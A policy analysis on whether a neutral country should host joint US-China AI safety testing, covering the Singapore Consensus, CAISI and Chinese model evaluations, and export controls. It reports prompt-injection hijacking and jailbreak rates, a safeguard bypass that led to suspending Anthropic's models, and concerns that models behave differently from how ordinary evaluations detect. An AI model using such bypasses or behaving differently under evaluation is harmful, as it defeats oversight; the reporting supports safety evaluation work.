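The case for convening scientists depends on competitors having something they can safely discuss. Song and colleagues call this an "area of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would benefit from sharing widely, even with competitors. They again compare developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but work together on safety information and standards. Bengio and colleagues make the stronger claim that agreeing on research priorities and sharing many of the results serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost".

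This claim covers some kinds of testing. Both editions include risk thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer or government should act. Song and colleagues add warnings to other countries, for instance if one country discovers that a new model would help criminals anywhere in the world. They exclude methods that draw more dangerous abilities out of a model, because these could be sensitive to share. The corresponding passage of the 2026 edition drops this exception and calls better evaluations of dangerous abilities "an area of shared global interest".

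The exception was a sensible one. Both editions take the idea of mutual interest from the study of cooperation between rivals by Bucknall and colleagues, which is more careful about testing than either of them. (It is not an independent check on the Consensus, because Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on all three documents.) The study compares four kinds of joint work:

| Kind of work | Example | Some risks of doing it with a rival |
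|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn how a data centre protects itself, or a hidden flaw lets one side fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country bends the rules to suit its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers for safety research | One side misuses the machines or plants a backdoor |
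| Evaluations | A joint test of a model's ability to attack computers | The rival learns secrets, or techniques that improve its own models |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research and protocols to be easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise avoiding either of the harder areas. Within evaluations, they see limited risk in writing a set of test questions together. A joint testing exercise is riskier because it may give the partner privileged access to the models and the systems that test them.

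Their best example of a sensitive method is adding "think step by step" to the prompt, which researchers found made language models do much better on many tasks. Testers need tricks like this, but this one also improves the model in ordinary use, and developers have since built it into the instructions of some of their reasoning models. A country that shares its best testing techniques may therefore help its rival build better models.

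This supports a host that convenes scientists over one that runs tests, at least as a first step, because drafting protocols is among the safer things rivals can do together. It also means that the safest topics to share are not always the ones a tester most needs.

### Infrastructure for outside evaluators

Section 1.5 of the 2026 edition covers what an operator would need. Bengio and colleagues report that academics now agree outsiders can examine a model more thoroughly with deeper access to it and to the company behind it, and that secure infrastructure can make such access possible. They want this infrastructure to allow double-blind tests where possible. They also expect independent testers to turn research into repeatable methods, objective reports and certification schemes, a role that the 2025 edition did not spell out.

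The section acknowledges several unsolved problems. Scrutiny, security and efficiency sometimes conflict, and developers have not put in place all the infrastructure that engineers could build. It is also unsettled which tests need which level of access, and how the results should affect decisions about a model. A month after the new edition came out, Google announced its double-blind trial with Singapore AISI, which narrowed that infrastructure gap a little, but the other questions remain open.

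Section 1.5 omits the political questions that matter most to a neutral host: where the infrastructure should be, who should own it and how two rival governments might choose a tester. It omits them because the document covers only technical research, not research on policy. Scientists from both countries could therefore endorse secure testing in principle without taking a position on whether Singapore, or anyone else, should test their countries' models.

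### Who took part

The lists of contributors show who was willing to be associated with the work. Neither edition breaks its participants down by country, but most of the affiliations are clear:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American developers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Chinese companies that build models | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei |
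| Chinese research institutions (selection) | Tsinghua, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai AI Lab, Beijing Academy of AI | Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Fudan |
| Chinese ministries and their think tanks | None | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) |
| US federal bodies | None | None |
| Other public bodies (selection) | Safety institutes of Britain, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea; EU AI Office | Safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea; EU AI Office; India's IT ministry |

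The biggest change is among the Chinese participants. In 2025 they were all researchers, and none came from the companies whose models a host would most want to test. A year later four large companies had joined, although DeepSeek and Moonshot had not. CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, contributed two people. Chinese organisations also gained influence over the text. They had two of the eight seats on the 2025 committee and five of the fourteen on its successor. That five includes Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation that also supplied one of the three lead writers.

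American developers attended both times, but the federal government, including CAISI, appears in neither year's list. The only American public body in the 2025 list is New York City's technology office. The closest link to CAISI in 2026 is Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a former chief technology officer of CAISI's predecessor. An official could have attended without contributing to the text, and neither edition gives a reason for the absence. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, influenced the first edition through its published research priorities.

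CnAISDA has no entry of its own either, but people from two of its members, Tsinghua and CAICT, helped to write the Consensus. If Singapore wants its methods used in official tests, CAISI's absence is a serious gap, because CAISI has little reason to adopt a text it had no part in. The 2025 edition says only that participants from 11 countries attended the first meeting, so Davies's report that "leaders from 11 countries", including the United States, were there is not good evidence of government support.

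### What has come of it

In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the agency behind the meetings, describe the Consensus as a research roadmap and a common language for international work, "not as an endpoint". If that is right, the Consensus should be judged by whether anyone has followed the roadmap.

There is little evidence about whether the Consensus has affected research funding. Teo said at the May 2026 meeting that she was encouraged by "offers of funding" for the research projects prioritised through the Consensus, but she named no donors or amounts. Singapore has set aside S$1 billion for a national AI research plan that includes work on responsible AI. Teo presented this as Singapore's own commitment and did not say that the Consensus had changed how the money is spent.

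There is even less evidence that the Consensus has influenced standards. No government or standards body appears to have adopted a rule because of it, and the main reports contain few rules that anyone could adopt. For example, they call for risk thresholds but do not set any. Singapore is starting to accredit private companies that test AI, which fits what Bengio and colleagues write about independent testers. But in her opening speech, Teo explained the scheme as a way to help organisations that use AI decide which testers to trust, and she did not attribute it to the Consensus.

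The effect on joint work is harder to judge. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers already collaborated more than those of any other two countries before the first meeting, so a new joint paper would be weak evidence of the meeting's effect. The clearest result is that the meeting happened again and Chinese companies came. This has some value because the new official dialogue had not yet begun, but it did not create much trust elsewhere. In September, less than four months after an Alibaba employee had contributed to the second edition, US agencies named Alibaba among the firms they accused of copying American models.

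The Consensus therefore shows that scientists and company researchers from both countries can agree on a list of problems, but it does not commit anyone to supplying a model, accepting a result or paying for the research.

### Methods before tests

Defenders of convening can reply that this is the wrong standard, because two countries that have not agreed on how to test cannot learn much from testing together. A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing any of the hundred break-in tasks each time it tries. A tester who allows one attempt per task will see it complete about 20, while a tester who allows ten and counts a task as completed if any attempt succeeds will see about 100 × (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>), or 89. If the first tester works in Beijing and the second in Washington, their governments could conclude that they had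 tested different models.

The testers have to agree on the number of attempts before they start, or at least record every attempt separately, and they can do either without moving any model across a border. It would not be enough for each side to state its method in the report. Imagine a second model that always completes the same 20 tasks and always fails the other 80. Like the first model, it scores 20 with one attempt, but it also scores 20 with ten. Someone who knows only the single-attempt scores cannot tell which model would be far more dangerous in the hands of a patient attacker.

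Bengio and colleagues want every evaluation report to document the version of the system, its environment, the task, the procedure for drawing out its abilities, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that connect the result to a risk. This list could be the starting point for a common report format. The next step would be for Singapore to invite testers from CAISI and CnAISDA's member institutions to fill it in, with an agreed number of attempts and set of tools. The exchange on testing practices that Bessent expects would need much the same material, whether or not Singapore supplied it.

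The reply is partly convincing, and it makes convening more than a substitute for testing. But a common method would probably leave out each side's best techniques, for the reason "think step by step" illustrates. Washington and Beijing could agree on ten attempts and a standard set of hacking tools while each kept a stronger set for its own use. Their published scores would then be comparable, but both would understate what the models can do. Each government would still have to take the other's word that it had followed the method.

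## The case for leaving tests to Washington and Beijing

Some analysts think a government can tolerate relying on its rival's account of how a test went. They argue that each country has strong reasons of its own to make its models safe, and that the two can learn enough about each other by talking directly and testing whatever models they can get. On this view, a third country would mostly add another party to negotiate with.

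### Safety on parallel tracks

Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now. Each government will therefore make the decisions that matter most at home, out of self-interest, whatever the other does. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* calls this "AI safety in parallel". An American company has good reason to stop its model from helping to design a pathogen, even if Beijing does nothing, because doing so protects Americans.

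Contact between the governments can help both sides build safer systems. It can also show each what the other is doing, so that neither races harder because it assumes the worst. Sheehan wants them to share ways of testing for dangerous abilities, even though some of these methods could also help a rival build better models. If a technique makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. He thinks the United States could learn from China too, because Chinese regulators already run a system of mandatory registration and testing.

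This approach doesn't require trust. If Chinese officials say that they take a risk seriously, the Americans can't just believe them, but they can often tell from a technical conversation whether the officials have thought hard about the problem. Washington would gain useful confidence that Beijing understands a risk, but no guarantee that Beijing will act on it. A developer can understand a risk and still skip the test before a launch. Sheehan concedes that his approach "might well prove insufficient".

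In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the official dialogue to bring technical experts from both governments together regularly to discuss a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The experts would compare how they test for these risks before a model's release and how they reduce them. The governments would not trade concessions, and red lines or limits on releases would have to wait until there was more trust. Chip exports, pressure on China to restrict open-weight models and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda.

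Even such a modest exchange can go wrong. The United States sent technical experts to a Geneva meeting on AI in May 2024, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander think a better model is the statement Biden and Xi made later that year that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side already wanted this for its own reasons, so they only had to negotiate when and how to say it.

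Neither article discusses a neutral host, but a host would have little to do under either approach. MacCarthy's separate plan for a neutral standards body would have to proceed outside the dialogue, because he and Schonander want the dialogue to avoid regulation.

Chinese views do not fit neatly on either side. Sun Chenghao, who thinks an alert system could work without strategic trust, favours a direct channel. The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supports discussions at the United Nations about an international institution for AI, and Beijing has since proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. But a UN body would also be a third party, so someone who prefers the UN to Singapore does not necessarily want to leave tests to the two powers. Washington would be hard to persuade to accept either host. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and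 Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the renamed CAISI's tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

### American tests of Chinese models

Much of the testing already happens without a host, which is the practical argument against using one. CAISI can download Chinese open-weight models and run them on its own servers, and in his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told it to publish evaluations of the leading ones.

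In the first of these, in September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, with the widest gaps in software engineering and hacking. On Cybench, a set of hacking problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 74% and DeepSeek's V3.1 solved 40%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

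DeepSeek did even worse on security. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

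CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. TechRepublic reports that V3.1 did so in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. Using a larger set of questions, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

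In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) expressed the gap in time and put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model i has an ability θ<sub>i</sub>, each task j has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the model solves the task with probability

p<sub>ij</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

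Fitting this formula to all the results places every model on one scale, on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 3<sup>460/200</sup>, or 12.5, times those of V4 Pro. On a task V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

The gap varies a lot between benchmarks, as this selection of CAISI's results shows:

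| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Yes | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |
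| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |

DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, while CAISI found it closer to the eight-month-old GPT-5. Both results can be accurate for the tasks used. V4 Pro may have been trained on some public tasks, which may partly explain its weaker results on the two private sets. This cannot be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro is also far behind on the public hacking tasks.

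The home advantage described earlier could also explain the gap. CAISI wrote PortBench, and outsiders cannot check whether its tasks suit American models. But the gap is similar on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which come from the ARC Prize Foundation, and this counts against CAISI's own tasks being the cause. The foundation is also American, so a critic could still object. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. Publishing a hash of the list beforehand would let others verify that.

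Its later findings were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model, made by a Beijing company, as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. None of the public hijacking attacks CAISI tried against it succeeded. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked for working attack code without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

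In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. British testers make a careless error less likely, but they come from a close American ally and would do little to satisfy a Chinese official who doubts CAISI's motives.

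Private companies have also run tests. The security firm Irregular found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The article adds that NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its own Claude Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, a set of flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56.

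That difference is 1.5 percentage points with a standard error of at least 2, so the two models are indistinguishable on this measure. Anthropic sells closed models and warns about the dangers of open ones, so it has an interest in showing that a Chinese open-weight model is dangerous. Its result still matters because ExploitBench is public, so others can repeat the test.

### Chinese tests of American models

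Chinese developers regularly compare their models with American ones. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 and other models on ExploitBench and found that only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better. The American and Chinese testers agree that the best American models are ahead at hacking, although they tested different sets of models and had opposite commercial interests.

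Chinese institutions with aims beyond promoting a product have also tested American models. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The laboratory ran the same tests on Chinese and American models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. In each area, a yellow line marked the point where a model needs stronger safeguards, and a red line marked the point where its development or use should stop.

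No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biology and chemistry. These results are more than a year old, and models have become much better at hacking since. The design is still useful because it applies the same thresholds to both countries' models.

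Concordia AI, the safety organisation that helped write the second Singapore Consensus, launched a monitoring platform in November 2025. Its first report covered 50 models from 15 companies, including the main American and Chinese developers, and examined cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It scores each model's dangerous abilities and safeguards separately, then combines the two scores into a risk index. The highest index values had risen over the previous year in all four areas.

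Chinese testers have less access to American models than CAISI does. CAISI tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with their filters switched off. Chinese testers generally get, at most, the filtered commercial service, and MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. If an American model gets a low hacking score in a Chinese test, the filters may therefore be the only reason.

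### Whether the tested side accepts the results

One-sided tests produce information, but there is little public evidence about whether the other side believes it. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the accusations of copying smears, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, but Beijing doesn't seem to have said anything comparable about CAISI's scores. It might accept them, not care about them, or not want to draw attention to them. Washington doesn't seem to have replied to the Shanghai or Concordia results either.

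Companies' actions are somewhat more informative. About a month after CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 would help build attack code, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of extra safety testing and added safeguards against malicious requests. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

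A Chinese company seems to have acted on a risk without any agreement with Washington, as Sheehan expects. But nothing shows that CAISI's report prompted the delay, and the new safeguards were weak. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack tasks, and Anthropic got around its safeguards with relatively simple techniques.

Journalists and politicians outside China have criticised CAISI more openly. Their objections support a neutral host only if they would not apply to exactly the same test run by a laboratory with no stake in the outcome.

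Some objections to CAISI's tests would clearly apply even if a neutral country had run them. CAISI's 2025 report claimed that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* points out that this claim rests on only one American model, GPT-5-mini. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's finding that the gap between American and Chinese models is widening with an index from Artificial Analysis, where the gap stays roughly constant. CAISI and Artificial Analysis use different tests, so their results can differ without either being dishonest.

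The tests of safeguards have a more serious problem. CAISI tested the American models as customers get them, with the developers' filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 from its bare weights. It acknowledges that Z.ai's service might give different results. The comparison is fair if the concern is an attacker who downloads the weights, but it is weak evidence about the safeguards a business gets when it buys access from Z.ai. CAISI could fix this by testing both the bare weights and Z.ai's service.

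Other objections are about CAISI itself. The Decoder says it "likely has its own political agenda", and critics can cite official statements to support this. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the first DeepSeek report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed American AI dominating. NIST also gives the renamed centre the job of helping "to ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards.

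In a letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, writes that one CAISI leader was forced out after four days and another resigned after three months (Khanna 2026). He also cites press reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing model assessments and had stopped publishing findings on Chinese censorship. These reports could leave readers unsure whether CAISI is withholding results, even if they trust the ones it publishes.

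| Objection | Does it stand whoever runs the test? | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The cost comparison used one American model | Yes | Comparing several models |
| Bare Chinese weights were compared with filtered American products | Yes | Testing the Chinese service too |
| The test counts agreement with party narratives as a fault | Yes | Leaving this out of any shared test |
| Private tasks may favour American models | Partly | Tasks written or checked by someone both sides trust |
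| Officials may hold back inconvenient results | No | A tester that neither government can silence |

Only the last two objections support using a neutral host. Beijing would reject a score for how often a model repeats Chinese Communist Party narratives even if a Swiss laboratory had calculated it, because the dispute is over which statements are misleading.

Some American fears would also remain if someone else ran the tests. In a joint report published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second House committee warn that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". A good result from CAISI would not reassure legislators who believe this, and one from a neutral host probably would not either.

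### What would change either side's mind

Supporters of a neutral host can reply that the current arrangement works mainly for Washington, and only while China's best models stay open. If China closes them, the United States will lose much of its access too. Both governments would then depend on talks, which can show that the other side understands a risk but not that its newest model is safe.

That is a strong reply, but it doesn't show that a host could get the models. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Triolo's view that giving Chinese institutions access to the latest American models is now "politically radioactive". Beijing would see only a report from a neutral test, which is much less than access, but the American government would still have to defend sending the model abroad for China's benefit.

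Supporters of parallel tracks should reconsider if a developer ignored a sound test by the rival government but fixed the problem after a third country confirmed it, or if both countries' best models became closed and the dialogue produced nothing either side could check. Supporters of a host should reconsider if neutral results were ignored as often as one-sided ones, or if the two governments began to act on each other's findings without a third country's help.

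An institute in a third country could gather some of this evidence without anyone's permission by downloading GLM-5.3, running ExploitBench with the same settings as CAISI and publishing the result. It shouldn't expect an exact match, since CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21% on this benchmark in one July report and UK AISI and CAISI gave it 24% in another. If the scores were close and Z.ai or the Chinese government responded to the institute after ignoring CAISI, that would suggest the identity of the tester matters. If they ignored both, the case for a host would be weaker, at least for open-weight models.

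## Which models a host could obtain

A tester in Singapore or Switzerland can download many of the leading Chinese models and run them without asking for permission. The leading American models are closed, so the tester needs the developer's consent to use them, and events since June 2026 suggest the tester may also need the US government's.

| | Public service | Version without safeguards | Weights |
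|---|---|---|---|
| American closed models | Yes, unless Washington or the developer restricts them | Only if the developer agrees, and possibly the US government | No |
| Chinese closed models | Yes, where the company sells abroad | Only if the developer agrees, and possibly the Chinese government | No |
| Open-weight models from either country | Usually | Yes, because the tester can remove the safeguards itself | Yes |

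A tester using the public service can even be wrong about which model it is testing. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that these two models, which Anthropic released in June, are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, with some of them lifted, to a much smaller group. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic passes certain Fable 5 questions about hacking or biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. An institute that bought access to Fable 5 and asked it for attack code might therefore end up grading Opus 4.8, and would need Mythos 5 to find out what the newer model can do.

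Some American models are open, and some Chinese models are closed. OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, but not those of its best models. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models but withheld those of Qwen3-Max, its largest at the time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability measured, so a host that tested only models it could download would miss the most capable ones.

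A host would also usually test models with published weights too late. A developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a host that finds a serious danger in one of these models can warn everyone but cannot undo the release. A closed model can be withdrawn from the market in an evening, as two were in June. A bad test result can therefore change the least for the models that are easiest for a host to obtain.

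### The June suspension

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US government to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

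*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which Amazon had found. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and says other public models could do the same. Whoever was right, a single finding by an outside company led to the product's removal from the market, with no published threshold for how serious a finding had to be. American developers will take this into account when deciding whether to lend a model to a foreign tester.

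The Commerce Department eased the controls on Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrew them for both models on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the company promised in return to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, so Washington kept some influence over later releases.

Foreign safety institutes seem to have had no exemption. Anthropic's statement describes a ban on "any foreign national" and mentions no exception, although Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) lists safety institutes outside the United States among those that lost out. The British government asked for an exemption, but its lobbying had produced little by 15 June, according to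 *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026). Chatham House reports that only American companies and agencies regained Mythos 5 on 26 June. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days.

### American rules on sending models abroad

The government did not publish its order, so its legal basis is known only from secondary sources. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Commerce relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the same phrase from the government's justification. Lawyers writing for Just Security had expected a different power under the same act, one that concerns weapons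 of mass destruction and that Commerce has often used to restrict chip exports to China.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which it tells a single company that it now needs a licence. According to Lawfare, such a letter takes effect immediately and without public consultation. A host could therefore sign an agreement with a developer, spend months preparing a test, and lose access to the model on the day the test was due to start.

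Lawyers disagree about whether the letter was lawful. Export-control experts told the Miami Herald that developers generally don't export their models, because customers use them remotely and the regulations do not cover remote use. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the letter required a licence for the models themselves, not for particular answers that might contain controlled information. Commerce withdrew the controls after 18 days, and no court appears to have settled the question.

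The answer would affect how a host designs its tests. If the critics are right, a tester in Singapore could query a model on a server in California without a licence. Sending the weights to Singapore would still be an export in the ordinary sense, because a copy of the file would cross a border. Holding the weights would therefore make a host most independent of American companies but also most exposed to American export law.

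Export controls could also limit which staff and observers may inspect a model. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, and the rules treat disclosures in third countries similarly. If a host in Singapore let a Chinese engineer inspect a controlled American model, Washington could treat this as a transfer to China even though the file never left the building. A licence for a neutral host could use the wording of the June letter that eased the controls, which, according to Tech Policy Press, exempted named organisations and their foreign employees. But the licence would also have to cover the Chinese observers, and it would be much harder to get Washington to approve that.

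In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a general rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, an amount of computing that only the largest training runs reach. The rule made exceptions for companies from 18 close partners, not including Singapore or Switzerland. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. If a similar rule returned, a host would at least know in advance which models need a licence.

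Open-weight models avoid these problems but still need hardware. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules on 16 November to require a licence for shipments to Singapore, so a host there might be free to download a large Chinese model but still need US approval for the hardware to run it.

Developers also set their own restrictions. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by Chinese firms from using its models, wherever they operate. The ban would cover a Chinese developer's Singapore subsidiary but not a Singapore government institute. A host that shared its access with Chinese testers would need Anthropic to waive the policy, or at least to agree in writing on who could use the account.

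### Chinese rules

The Chinese government has comparable powers over Chinese closed models. In 2020 it added several AI technologies, including some for interactive interfaces, to its catalogue of technologies that companies need a licence to export. The wording predates today's chatbots, so officials have room to decide whether it covers a given model. Chinese data law also requires a security assessment before companies send "important data" abroad. Model weights may not count as such data, but records of Chinese users' conversations with a model might, and a tester would want those records to make its tasks realistic.

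A Chinese company can publish a model's weights, as many have done, yet it might need permission to lend an unpublished model to one laboratory in Geneva. Moving the company abroad would not necessarily help. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) reports that Beijing ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore.

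Beijing may also limit who can travel. An executive at the data company Bright Data told Ang that researchers at some of his Chinese customers cannot leave the country without telling the government. This is one person's remark about unnamed firms, and it describes a reporting requirement rather than a travel ban. But the engineers who built a Chinese model may not be able to fly to the host country at short notice if the model fails to run.

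### The copying accusations

In September, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of copying American models through distillation, which China denies. Lim and Kok report that the agencies also thought the firms had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". That may be the most damaging part of the accusation for a shared test site, because a developer that believes it will not put much trust in a promise from Beijing about how Chinese participants would use the material they see.

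A safety test produces material that is useful for copying a model. Testers give the model hard tasks and record each step of its work. A hacking test with 200 tasks, ten attempts at each and 50,000 tokens (fragments of words) per attempt would leave the host with 100 million tokens of worked solutions. Far less can be useful. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues made an open Alibaba model much better at competition mathematics by training it on 1,000 worked answers from a Google model.

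The risk a test site adds depends on the level of access. If the host uses the public service, the added risk is small, because a determined copier can already collect similar answers through ordinary accounts. The added risk is much larger if the host gets a version without safeguards, because nobody can buy that version's answers to hacking questions. Developers also have reason to worry about misuse. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

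The host could withhold the transcripts from both governments and release only scores, using a secure enclave to enforce this. That would address the copying, but an American company that lent its model would still face the political problem of working alongside firms that its own government accuses of theft. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that the official dialogue could take up distillation in future meetings. Agreed rules on the use of test transcripts would be a modest first step.

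### Who gets models before release

The American government gets first access to new American models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after their release. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 asks companies to share models with advanced hacking abilities with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them. Sharing is voluntary, but RUSI notes that the threshold for coverage is classified. A foreign host would therefore have to wait for these models and would not know which ones the order covers.

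Britain, a close ally of the United States, can test some American models before release, but it can lose that access quickly. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes UK AISI as the best-funded government body that regularly tests the most powerful models. Yet The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic released the model on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI, though comparable American organisations had access. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes this to an order from the White House. That explanation is uncertain, since Anthropic has given no reason and UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week.

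By late September it was publicly known that the White House wanted American officials to review new models before UK AISI did, "because they're American companies", as quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Britain lobbied successfully against this. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again share unreleased models with the institute. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said he was very confident that the tests would go ahead. But he also told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit.

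| Tester | Access to American closed models | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Before release, by voluntary agreement | Tested OpenAI and Anthropic models with filters off |
| UK AISI | Before release, by voluntary agreement; interrupted in September, restored in October | GPT-6 Astra |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | After release, following months of talks | Mythos 5, but not Mythos 5.1 |
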